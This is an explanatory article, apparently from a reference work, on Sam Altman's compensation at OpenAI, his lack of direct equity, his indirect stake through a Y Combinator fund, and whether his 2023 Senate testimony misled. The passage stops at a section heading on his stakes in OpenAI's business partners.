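# Sam Altman's Pay, Equity and Indirect Stake in OpenAI

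## What Altman told the Senate, and what the tax filings say he is paid

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Chief executives of companies that size usually own a good part of them, and their shares tend to matter far more than their salary. Altman has said for years that he owns no shares in OpenAI and draws only a small salary. He said so most famously on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee about regulating artificial intelligence.

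Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make for AI. Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and independent audits. Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then suggested that Altman made a lot of money. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Altman begins a sentence, breaks off and answers, "I get paid enough for health insurance. I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy told him that he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman said he was doing the job because he loved it.

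The answer contains a claim about pay and a claim about ownership, and they need different evidence. OpenAI's tax returns record pay but show little about ownership. Altman made the ownership claim without a qualifier such as "directly" or "in my own name". Neither man mentioned Y Combinator (YC), the startup investor that Altman ran before he worked full-time at OpenAI. Critics later argued that an interest he held through a YC fund made the answer misleading.

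In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) also told the senators that most of OpenAI's directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity in the company. This does not cover his own holdings because, although he sat on the board, he was chief executive and therefore not an independent director. A month later, Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported his explanation that he went without shares because he already had "enough money".

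### Who owns OpenAI

Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's. Equity at OpenAI has changed form twice, and in May 2023 it was not ordinary stock.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit has no owners, so nobody could hold equity in it. It relied on donations, which totaled $33.2 million in 2017 and $49.9 million in 2018, according to the filing data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*.

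In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership under the nonprofit to raise money from investors and give employees a stake. According to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022, the nonprofit kept control through the general partner, which had the power to run the business. Investors and employees could collect profits up to a cap. Everything above it belonged to the nonprofit, which also had a small investment in return for contributing its original assets. So when Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, he meant that he had no capped claim on the profits of this for-profit arm.

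In October 2025, a restructuring replaced the capped arrangement and turned OpenAI's business into a for-profit company with ordinary shares, still under the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit changed its name from OpenAI Inc. to the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. After the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

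A person can have a stake in such a company without appearing among its shareholders. Direct equity means shares, or rights to shares, held in a person's own name, including ordinary stock and, before 2025, an employee's capped claim. An indirect interest is a claim on a fund or firm that owns shares in the company. As a hypothetical example, suppose a fund owns 1% of a company and an investor owns 2% of the fund. If the company's value rises by $100 billion, the fund gains $1 billion and the investor gains $20 million before fees. The investor doesn't appear on the company's list of owners and could truthfully say, "I hold no shares in the company."

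### How to read a Form 990

In the years up to 2024, OpenAI was a private company, so it did not have to publish executive pay as a listed company does. But its nonprofit parent had to file Form 990, the annual public tax return for US nonprofits, which lists the pay of officers and directors.

The form has one column for pay from the nonprofit and another for pay from "related organizations", which at OpenAI means the for-profit companies that the nonprofit controls. The figures in both come from the wage and payment slips that employers send to the IRS, so they cover taxable pay. A third column estimates other compensation from either source, such as retirement contributions and untaxed benefits, including the employer's share of health insurance premiums.

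An organization related to OpenAI's nonprofit pays Altman. The nonprofit itself has reported paying him $0 in every return from 2016 to 2024. For the last three of those years, it also reported that he spent about 5 hours a week on the nonprofit and 35 on related organizations.

Schedule J, a supplement to the form, breaks pay down further, but it covers current officers and directors only if their pay and benefits total more than $150,000. Altman has never reached that threshold, so the form lists his benefits as a single unexplained sum.

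All of these are OpenAI's own figures. They still carry some weight because the returns are signed under penalty of perjury, and Altman himself is the signing officer on those for 2023 and 2024.

### Altman's pay from 2016 to 2024

The 2022 and 2024 figures come from the two returns already mentioned, and the 2023 figures come from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. The figures for earlier years come from ProPublica's republished data from the same series of filings.

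| Year | From the nonprofit | From related organizations | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 (each year) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 2019 | $0 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $0 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $0 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $0 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $0 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $0 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

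Altman's pay begins in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit partnership. The low figure for 2019 probably covers only part of the year.

Altman's pay for 2023 totaled $76,001, of which $11,044 was other compensation rather than salary. This total is the number people most often repeat as his salary, though it is out of date.

The 2024 total is $37,673 higher, an increase of about half. His taxable pay rose by only $681, while his other compensation more than quadrupled. OpenAI gives no reason for the jump. Schedule J does break down the pay of three other people on the 2024 return, and all of their "other compensation" is untaxed benefits. Altman's may well be too, although his figure is about double that of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and president.

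In each year from 2020 onward, Altman's taxable pay has been within about 2% of the lowest salary at which California lets an employer treat an executive as exempt from overtime. That floor is twice the state minimum wage for full-time work. In 2022 the minimum wage at larger employers was $15 an hour, which made the floor $62,400 for a year of 2,080 hours, exactly what OpenAI reported for Altman. OpenAI doesn't say that the floor is the reason for his pay, but it looks very much as if he takes roughly the least that the company can pay a full-time salaried executive.

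Committees formally set Altman's pay. In its 2022 return, OpenAI reported that a committee of directors with no personal financial stake in the decision had determined the chief executive's pay using data on comparable jobs. For 2024, it reported that the compensation committee had approved his pay in a prior year. His pay was far below the market rate.

According to the same returns, Brockman received $240,176 in taxable pay and $24,013 in other compensation in 2024. His total of $264,189 was 2.3 times Altman's. Bret Taylor, who joined the board as its chair in November 2023, received $140,000 as an outside director in 2024, for about five hours a week. So did two other outside directors, Adam D'Angelo and Susan Desmond-Hellmann. Seven of the eight outside directors had more taxable pay that year than Altman.

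The pay gap between Altman and Brockman is recent, though. In 2023 OpenAI reported $65,000 in taxable pay for Brockman, about the same as for Altman, so Altman was not the only one on a token salary when he spoke to Kennedy. But such low pay was unusual among the early research staff. In 2016, when Altman took nothing, the research director Ilya Sutskever received $1.9 million.

Taken literally, "enough for health insurance" understates what Altman earned. In 2023 he had $64,957 of taxable pay on top of $11,044 in other compensation, which would have included any employer health cover. But the phrase holds up well as an answer to Kennedy's question, which was whether he made a lot of money. Altman may also have meant only that he drew just enough salary to be on the payroll and in the company's insurance plan, which would fit with his pay being close to the legal minimum. The phrase describes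 his larger 2024 package less accurately, but it is still not misleading. OpenAI reported a total of $421,693 for Altman from 2016 to 2024, less than the researcher John Schulman received in 2018 alone.

### What the form can reveal about shares

Low pay does not settle the claim about equity. If OpenAI had given Altman ordinary stock as wages, its value would have counted as taxable pay, and $65,638 is too little to include much stock. But before the 2025 restructuring OpenAI did not grant ordinary stock, and from 2019 its for-profit arm granted "profits interests", which are rights to a share of future profits and growth. A new profits interest is valued at $0 on the day it is granted, because its holder would receive nothing if the business closed that day and paid out its owners. It can later become very valuable without the gain ever appearing in the pay columns of Form 990, so a person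 could hold a very large stake in OpenAI and still appear on the return with a five-figure income.

Filers must state on Schedule J whether anyone listed on the return took part in an equity-based pay arrangement and, if so, list the people and amounts. OpenAI answered yes and gave the number of people without naming them. In its 2022 return, it reported nine holders of profits interests for 2019, nine for 2020, six for 2021 and four for 2022. It reported three in each of its 2023 and 2024 returns.

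Those counts are more informative than they look, because the returns do name everyone who could be included in them. The 2022 return lists eleven people. Six of them were outside directors. That leaves Altman and four others: Brockman, Sutskever, the secretary and treasurer Chris Clark, and Rosemary Campbell of the technical staff. OpenAI reported four holders. The same sum works in all six years from 2019 to 2024. Take away the outside directors and Altman, and the number of people left equals the number of holders. (For 2023 one also has to take away Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for ten days that November.)

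This evidence is circumstantial, but the simplest explanation is that Altman held no profits interest and that his answer to Kennedy was correct as far as direct equity goes. The totals would be the same if Altman held a profits interest and one of the other staff members did not. But that would have to be true in all six years, even though the employees changed and the company used these interests to pay its staff.

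The form is nearly useless for identifying an indirect interest, because Schedule J covers equity received as compensation, and a stake in an outside investment fund is not compensation from OpenAI. Directors and officers must disclose conflicts every year under a policy that the board's audit committee oversees, and a fund that owned part of OpenAI would probably appear there. Those disclosures are not attached to the return, however, and OpenAI stated for 2024 that it makes no documents public except as the law requires.

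In its tax returns for 2023 and 2024, OpenAI said the nonprofit had not paid any listed person based on the nonprofit's revenue or net earnings, or those of a related organization. It also said the nonprofit had done no reportable business with its officers or companies they control. That second answer does not cover OpenAI's commercial contracts, which run through its for-profit companies. It also would not cover deals between the nonprofit and a company in which Altman was only one investor among several.

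## Why Altman holds no shares, and the proposals to give him some

If the tax returns are a good guide, Altman did not receive the equity that OpenAI gave to Brockman, Sutskever and much of the staff. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Fortune (2026). Altman's two main explanations for having none are that he did not need the money and that OpenAI's board needed directors without a stake.

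Altman explained why he held no shares at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco on 22 June 2023. He said he had "enough money" and got "selfish" benefits from the job, such as having an impact, hearing interesting conversations and leading an interesting life. Robison reported that he had originally gone without a stake to keep a majority of the board independent of the company. He also said he had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he again linked his lack of equity to the board's makeup, according to an automated summary by TubeGraph.

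Nobody can verify Altman's motives, but his claim to have enough money is at least plausible. *Sam Altman could be in for a massive payday* (Smith, 2024) reported that Forbes and Bloomberg put his fortune at between $1 billion and $2 billion in September 2024, without counting anything from OpenAI. Paul Graham, the founder of Y Combinator and Altman's mentor, told the *New York Times* in March 2023 that Altman probably did have enough money, and offered another possible explanation, that "he likes power." Altman's reason about the board is easier to check because OpenAI published the rule.

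### What the 2019 rule required

A disinterested director has no personal financial stake in the decision before the board. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit partnership in *OpenAI LP* on 11 March 2019, it said that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time. It also said that only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any payout to them.

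So the rule limited how many directors could hold stakes, without singling out the chief executive. Fortune (2023) wrote in the week of Altman's firing that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI, but that is stricter than the published rule and does not fit the evidence that Brockman and Sutskever held profits interests while on the board. Whether the published rule left room for Altman to hold a stake depended on the size of the board.

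| Board | Directors | Most who could hold stakes | Holders if Altman had taken a stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| November 2023, before the firing | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| September 2024 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

The last column assumes that no outside director had a stake and, for 2022, that all nine directors on the tax return served at the same time.

In March 2019 the board consisted of Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and five people from outside the company. All three employees could have held stakes and still been a minority, but a fourth holder would have brought the total to half the board. One of the outsiders, Reid Hoffman, had a charitable foundation that had invested in OpenAI. If the lawyers had counted that as his stake, Altman would have been the fourth holder.

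The rule clearly prevented Altman from holding shares only under the six-person board of November 2023. *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, lists the board's members as the same three co-founders and three independent directors. Even then, adding one more outside director would have allowed him to hold shares. By September 2024 the rule was no longer an obstacle, because Brockman and Sutskever were no longer on the board and Altman was its only insider.

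For most of the period, then, the rule made it convenient for Altman to hold no shares but did not require it. Holding none left room for another director to have a stake, and it let him vote on matters such as payouts to investors and staff, which he could not have done with a stake. OpenAI did not define "financial stakes" in the announcement, so it is unclear whether an interest held through a fund would have counted.

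### The reported 7% stake

On 25 September 2024, Hu and Cai reported in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (Reuters) that OpenAI was planning to restructure, citing unnamed sources. The plan would end the nonprofit's control of the for-profit business, remove the cap on investors' returns, and give Altman equity for the first time. The sources did not know how much he would receive. Lawyers and shareholders were still working on the plan, and any change needed the approval of the nonprofit's board.

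Bloomberg supplied a number. Its sources said that OpenAI was considering a stake of 7%, worth about $10 billion.

Altman responded to the reports at a staff meeting on 26 September. According to an employee who spoke to CNBC, he said there was no plan to give him a "giant equity stake" and added, "There are no current plans here." He and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, also told staff that investors were worried about his having no shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*). The board's chair, Bret Taylor, said in a statement reported the same day that the directors had discussed whether to give Altman equity but had not discussed specific figures or made a decision (Hu, 2024, *OpenAI chair says board has discussed equity compensation for CEO Sam Altman*).

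These accounts conflict less than the headlines did. Taylor confirmed on the record that the board had discussed an equity grant. The 7% figure came from anonymous sources, and Taylor's statement rules out only that the board had discussed it, so lawyers or investors could have been working with that number before it reached the directors. Altman denied a "giant" stake and "current" plans, which is narrower than denying that anyone had raised the idea. Nobody, including the anonymous sources, said the board had approved anything.

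A 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation OpenAI was seeking in its fundraising. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, which would make 7% worth about $60 billion. Altman would have ended up with less, because OpenAI has issued new shares since 2024 and each issue shrinks the percentage that existing holders own. In the March 2026 round alone, investors put in $122 billion, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼落榜，OpenAI总裁255亿杀进全美富豪前50* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. If all of that money bought new shares, those investors got about 14% of the company, and a 7% stake would have fallen to 6%, worth about $51 billion. Earlier rounds would have reduced it further.

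In May 2025 OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It gave up that part of the restructuring to win the approval of the state attorneys general, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI could still grant Altman shares, since a company controlled by a nonprofit can issue them to its chief executive.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025 and said that day that Altman would not get a stake (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). The directors had approved the terms unanimously, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. This is the only plan the board is known to have approved, and it gave Altman no shares even though everyone else's claims became ordinary stock.

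Altman once cited board independence as his reason for holding no shares. The board now consists of him and ten independent directors, who would remain independent if he received shares.

### Whether the chief executive should own shares

Investors usually want a chief executive to gain and lose along with them. Goldman, Hays and Kopytoff (2024), in *Why investors want startup founders to own equity*, asked several people who invest in startups or advise on their pay about this. Andy Harrison, who runs the venture firm S32, said investors would typically be concerned about a chief executive whose interests were not aligned with theirs. Karthee Madasamy of MFV Partners thought it odd that Altman had no equity already, because a founder in his position would typically still own 7% or more. Jody Thelander, a pay consultant, put the median stake at around 6.5% for male founders whose companies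 had raised more than $90 million.

Although 7% was an ordinary share by that standard, the timing was unusual. Founders normally get their shares at the start, when the shares may well turn out to be worthless. Altman would have received his at a valuation of $150 billion, so most of the $10.5 billion would have been for growth that had already happened. Madasamy suggested that people might be reacting to the impression that Altman was suddenly cashing in. A former employee called the "optics" difficult because Altman had long used his lack of equity as a sign of OpenAI's good intentions.

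The case against giving Altman shares rests on OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at most work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's directors are supposed to put that mission first, whereas Harrison assumes that a chief executive should try to make the company more valuable. OpenAI said in 2019 that it would be willing to merge with another organization that shared its values, to avoid a dangerous race, even if its investors got nothing. A chief executive with 7% of a $150 billion company could lose up to $10.5 billion by recommending that merger. Without shares, he would not face that loss, though he might well lose his job. Tracy Barba, who studies venture capital ethics at Santa Clara University, worried more broadly that the stake and the restructuring might lead investors and company leaders to put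 financial returns ahead of AI's long-term effects on society.

Altman seems to have used a version of this argument himself. A source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" for him to take a stake and he was pushing back. He reportedly said that people who did not understand his wish to reach helpful AGI faster shouldn't be investing.

The mission argument is sound, but it covers only Altman's incentives. Brockman, Sutskever, the staff and the investors all had money at stake while Altman had no shares. When the nonprofit's board fired him in November 2023, Microsoft and the employees got him reinstated within days. The *Harvard Law Review* article *Artificial Intelligence* treats this as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. A chief executive without shares still has to keep employees and investors happy. Even without OpenAI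 shares, Altman has a fortune invested in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI.

### Altman calls it a mistake

By the autumn of 2026 Altman had changed his mind. In an interview that *Vanity Fair* recorded on 11 September and published on 5 October, he said that going without equity had been a mistake because most people do not think about the world that way, and he called it "this big trust-destroying thing". He said he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted, and he wished he had just taken the stock. When the interviewer, Mark Guiducci, asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He also said he wanted to have the most interesting and impactful job in the world and to leave a mark.

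His account of his motives has changed little since 2023, when he talked about impact and an interesting life, except that he now comes close to accepting the explanation Graham offered that year. His regret is about how other people interpreted his decision, which is odd, since he had presented his lack of shares to the Senate as a reason to believe he was not in it for the money. The regret also bears on the 2019 rule, because if the rule had barred him from owning shares, he would have had no choice to regret.

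People found the arrangement hard to believe because of the amount of money involved. When Forbes published its list of the 400 richest Americans in September 2026, Huxiu compared the two OpenAI co-founders, Brockman and Altman. Forbes estimated Brockman's fortune at about $25.5 billion and ranked him 45th. Nearly all of that came from his stake in OpenAI, which Forbes put at just under 3%. It estimated Altman's fortune at about $3.3 billion, $1.1 billion short of the list's cutoff.

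The estimate for Brockman is easy to check, since 3% of $852 billion is $25.6 billion. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that his stake was worth more than $20 billion and closer to $30 billion. Sutskever, who had left the company two years earlier, put his own stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The Forbes figures are estimates of private wealth, and Brockman's wealth is mostly on paper because OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange. Still, if Altman had received a stake like Brockman's, he would be more than eight times as rich.

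### The postponed stock market listing

A stock market listing would make shares like Brockman's much easier to sell. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It had not decided when to go ahead, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

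The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, then reported that OpenAI was leaning toward delaying its IPO until 2027 because its advisers were worried about volatile technology stocks and the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its own IPO. Altman gave different reasons in September. He told *Fortune*, "I would say not 2026," and pointed to the work that safety and alignment would require and the need for industry and governments to cooperate (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*).

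Both reasons may have played a part. Altman's reason is a little easier to believe because he has no shares of his own to sell, so he gives up no payday by waiting. But The Decoder also reported that he was pushing for a valuation of $1 trillion, so he evidently still cares about the company's price.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a new plan to give Altman shares. The June filing is confidential, so outsiders cannot check it for one. Before an IPO, OpenAI would have to publish a prospectus that lists the shares its directors and top executives own and discloses any grant made to Altman by then.

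## The indirect stake through Y Combinator

Altman has a financial interest in OpenAI through his share in a YC-run fund that owns a small part of the company. He confirmed this in court on 12 May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

In March 2023, about six weeks before the Senate hearing, a *New York Times* profile had already mentioned that Altman stood to make a little money from an old YC investment in OpenAI. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that this was all he stood to gain from OpenAI's success, and that the amount was "immaterial".

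A version of OpenAI's web page on its structure, dated 28 June 2023, stated that Altman "does not hold equity directly" and added, "His only interest is indirectly through a Y Combinator investment fund". According to the page, the fund had made a "small investment" in OpenAI before Altman worked there full-time. The page that OpenAI published for its 2025 restructuring no longer mentions his interest.

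### Which fund invested, and when

Neither OpenAI's statement nor Altman's reported testimony gives the fund's name, the date or the sum, and nobody else seems to have published them.

Nobody could buy a piece of OpenAI while it was only a nonprofit, so the YC fund must have invested in the for-profit partnership or in a company attached to it. OpenAI announced that partnership in March 2019, the month Altman gave up the YC presidency to run OpenAI. If the fund invested before he was full-time at OpenAI, it probably did so in the few months before the announcement, while the partnership was being set up. Altman was then running YC and sitting on OpenAI's board, so he had a role on both sides of the deal.

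This investment is separate from the earlier support OpenAI received from YC Research, a nonprofit that Altman started while he ran YC. Lessin reports in *Y Combinator Launches Research Non-Profit* that Altman financed the nonprofit with $10 million of his own money. Massa and Galpotthawela (2024) report in *OpenAI’s $86 billion valuation isn’t even part of Sam Altman’s fortune* that it later backed OpenAI. A gift to a nonprofit buys no shares. The same applies to the $3.75 million that Altman testified he gave OpenAI at the start and the roughly $38 million that Musk gave.

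Altman also testified that he gave early employees "a multiple of that" in equity interests he held, presumably in other companies.

### How much it is worth

Calculating Altman's indirect stake requires knowing what fraction of OpenAI YC owns and what fraction of YC's holding belongs to Altman. A rough estimate exists for the first fraction but not for the second.

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, reported in May 2026 that YC owns about 0.6% of OpenAI, citing an unnamed person who knows several of the company's investors (Gruber, 2026). At the $852 billion valuation of March 2026, that stake would be worth about $5.1 billion. The figure is secondhand and comes from a single source, and Gruber doesn't specify whether one YC fund holds the whole stake or several do.

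The figures below show what Altman's interest would be worth if Gruber's source is right, using three guesses at his share of YC's holding. They use valuations reported in June 2023 (just after the Senate hearing), March 2024 and March 2026.

| Altman's share of YC's holding | OpenAI at $27 billion (2023) | OpenAI at $86 billion (2024) | OpenAI at $852 billion (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.16 million | $0.5 million | $5 million |
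| 1% | $1.6 million | $5.2 million | $51 million |
| 5% | $8.1 million | $26 million | $256 million |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 are probably somewhat low, because YC's percentage would have been higher before OpenAI issued its more recent shares. But the fund's claim was still capped in those years, which would have made it worth less than an ordinary share.

The range is wide because nobody has explained what kind of interest Altman has. People who put money into a venture fund get it back along with most of the profit. The people who run the fund usually share a cut of the profit, commonly 20%. If Altman was one investor among many, his share could easily be a fraction of 1%. If he was entitled to a quarter of a 20% cut, he would get 5% of the profit. That second arrangement is hypothetical, though it would be plausible for a firm's president.

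Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, guessed in December 2023 that the interest "may well be worth tens of millions". At the $86 billion valuation, if YC owned 0.6% of OpenAI, Altman would need about 4% of YC's holding for his interest to be worth even $20 million. That is possible, but near the high end of the range. Today, 0.4% of YC's holding would be enough. Altman has called his interest a "tiny, tiny sliver". As a description of the percentage, that could be true in every row of the table, since even the $256 million in the bottom corner is only 0.03% of OpenAI.

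The 2025 restructuring may have made Altman's small indirect stake more valuable, even though it gave him no shares. In 2019 OpenAI had capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so a fund that invested $10 million could collect at most $1 billion. If the YC fund still held its claim in October 2025, that cap disappeared when the claim became ordinary stock.

The trial didn't provide a value for Altman's indirect stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg Government reported that he confirmed the interest through Y Combinator, but its report gave no value. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies, with their values at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). But those were companies that had done business with OpenAI, and their values don't show what his interest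 in OpenAI is worth.

An IPO might not reveal Altman's indirect stake either. The ownership table in a prospectus counts shares that a person has the power to vote or sell, and a passive investor in a fund normally has neither power over the fund's shares. The table lists outside holders only if they own more than 5%, so YC, at 0.6%, would not appear. OpenAI could therefore follow the rules and list zero shares for Altman, though it could choose to add a note about the fund.

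### Paul Graham as a character witness

Gruber wanted the YC figure for another reason. He argued that journalists who quote Paul Graham on Altman's character should mention Graham's financial interest in OpenAI, though he added that this interest doesn't make Graham's opinion invalid. Graham and his wife, Jessica Livingston, are two of YC's four founders. In April 2026 the *New Yorker* quoted Graham several times in a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman could be trusted.

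That seems right, and it applies to more than one article. The Ringer's *Do You Always Tell the Truth?* (2026) reports that late that month, as the trial began, Graham wrote that he did not think Altman was "less honest than Elon". A reader weighing that remark would want to know about YC's stake in OpenAI.

But Gruber overstates Graham's personal stake when he puts it in the billions of dollars. Gruber's own estimate values the whole YC holding at about $5.1 billion, and much of that presumably belongs to outside investors in YC's funds. Graham would need about 40% of it to have even $2 billion. Graham also hasn't been very generous in what he says about Altman. Gruber himself had noticed that Graham kept insisting YC did not fire Altman but never quite called him trustworthy.

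### Whether the Senate answer misled

Marcus was an early critic of what Altman told Senator Kennedy. He wrote that "I have no equity in OpenAI" was only "half the truth" and that Altman should have disclosed the YC interest. Molo made the same complaint in court in 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

Put in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Kennedy asked Altman about money.
2. Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI.
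3. He had an indirect interest in OpenAI at the time.
4. A listener would take his answer to mean that he had no such interest.
5. The interest was large enough to matter.

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, which is most naturally a question about income. Altman could have stopped after the health insurance, but he brought up equity himself. That weakens the defense that Kennedy hadn't asked about it, because if someone volunteers a fact about his finances to show that he isn't in a job for the money, people will assume there is nothing else to tell.

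His statement about equity was true in the ordinary sense of the word. Someone whose pension fund owns Microsoft shares wouldn't normally say "I have equity in Microsoft." A company spokesman, Steve Sharpe, told Massa and Galpotthawela in 2024 that Altman didn't hold any of the profit-participation units that some employees had received either, which fits the tax returns. So the newsletter Tech Brew was too quick to write during the trial that Altman had denied having an equity stake "when, it now appears, he did". Still, Altman's answer to Kennedy didn't include the word "directly", which OpenAI had used in its 2023 statement, evidently because somebody at the company thought it was needed.

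Nobody now disputes that Altman had an indirect interest in OpenAI. He was running YC when its fund invested, so he must have known about the deal.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, an essay about a former OpenAI director's criticisms of Altman, argues that Altman is widely known as an active venture investor, so everyone knows he has indirect interests connected with OpenAI, and a claim to have no financial interest must be about direct ones. This is more plausible for OpenAI's board, whose knowledge the essay was discussing. It doesn't work well for a Senate hearing, because a senator could know that Altman had invested in hundreds of startups without knowing that OpenAI was one of them. Kennedy responded that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent, which suggests that he took the answer to mean Altman had no financial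 upside.

A better defense is that the YC interest was disclosed elsewhere, which makes it unlikely that Altman was trying to hide it from the public. He had discussed his finances with a national newspaper that printed the interest before the hearing, and OpenAI published it soon afterward. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* quotes deposition testimony from Musk's lawsuit in which a witness, whom the site doesn't name, recalled seeing the interest on OpenAI's website "for as long as I can remember" but could not recall when the board first learned of it. These disclosures don't change what Altman's audience heard at the hearing, and few senators would have searched a newspaper profile for a sentence about the interest.

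Under American law, a literally true answer is not perjury, even if the witness meant it to mislead. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1973. Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt, was under oath when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one, and Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but he didn't mention that he had had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The court threw out his perjury conviction and held that the questioner is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and asking again.

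Altman's case is milder than Bronston's. Bronston dodged a direct question about himself. Kennedy never asked Altman about indirect interests, and Altman may simply have given his usual short answer. There is no public record of any charge against Altman over his answer. But the *Bronston* ruling only settles what counts as perjury. The justices accepted that Bronston's reply implied something false, and a person can mislead an audience without committing perjury.

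The usual defense, that Altman's interest was too small to matter, is weaker than it sounds. He told Kennedy about his salary but not the interest, and the salary was probably worth less. The interest was almost certainly trivial next to his fortune in May 2023. Bloomberg valued him at $2 billion or more the following March without counting any stake in OpenAI, so even the $8.1 million in the table's bottom row would have been about 0.4% of his wealth. But if YC held 0.6% of OpenAI, the interest was worth more than his roughly $65,000 of taxable pay for 2023 unless he owned less than about 0.04% of YC's holding.

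On balance, Altman's answer was true but incomplete, and it probably gave the senators a mistaken impression, though there is little sign that he intended to. How much that mattered depends on the size of his percentage interest, which he could publish at any time. If it is 0.1%, critics have spent three years on an interest now worth about $5 million, a small part of his billions. If it is 5%, "immaterial" would be hard to defend today, even if it was a fair description in 2023.

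## Financial interest without shares: the critics and the Musk trial

Altman's biggest known financial interest in OpenAI's decisions comes from his stakes in companies that have done business with it. At the end of 2025 those stakes were worth more than $2 billion, probably far more than his YC interest.

A conflict of interest exists when someone in authority at an organization could benefit financially from a decision they make there. The IRS's instructions for Form 990 define it similarly and include indirect benefits, such as a gain to a business the person is closely tied to. A person can therefore have a conflict without owning any part of the organization. For example, a mayor who owns a paving company has a conflict whenever the city needs a road, even if he gives the contract to someone else.

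Because Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, he doesn't profit directly when the company becomes more valuable. He can still profit from what it buys, whom it pays and where it invests.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests outside investors' money in young AI companies. It carried OpenAI's name, but Altman legally owned and controlled it until 2024. By May 2023 the fund had raised about $175 million from 14 investors, according to the filings collected in Non-GAAP's *OpenAI Startup Fund*, a post in a corporate governance newsletter.

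Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, said on the *TED AI Show* in May 2024 that he had not told the board he owned the fund, while constantly claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Non-GAAP quotes a *New York Times* report that some directors worried he was using the fund to "skirt accountability" to the nonprofit.

OpenAI replied that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to get started and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. It said he had invested none of his own money in the fund and had no financial interest in it. In March 2024 Altman handed control to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund.

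A person can control a venture fund and earn nothing from it by giving up the fees and share of profits that fund managers normally collect. If Altman did so, he controlled the Startup Fund without a claim on its profits. The fund's partnership agreement would show whether he did, but OpenAI hasn't published it. His YC interest, by contrast, gives him a claim on profits but no control.

Toner's complaint about money is weak, since nobody has shown that Altman profited from the fund. But OpenAI's reply doesn't answer her complaint about disclosure. The directors were supposed to supervise Altman, and they would have wanted to know that he, rather than the company, controlled a $175 million fund with OpenAI's name on it. Directors shouldn't have to research their own chief executive, even though they could have found this in the fund's regulatory filings.

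### His stakes in OpenAI's business partners

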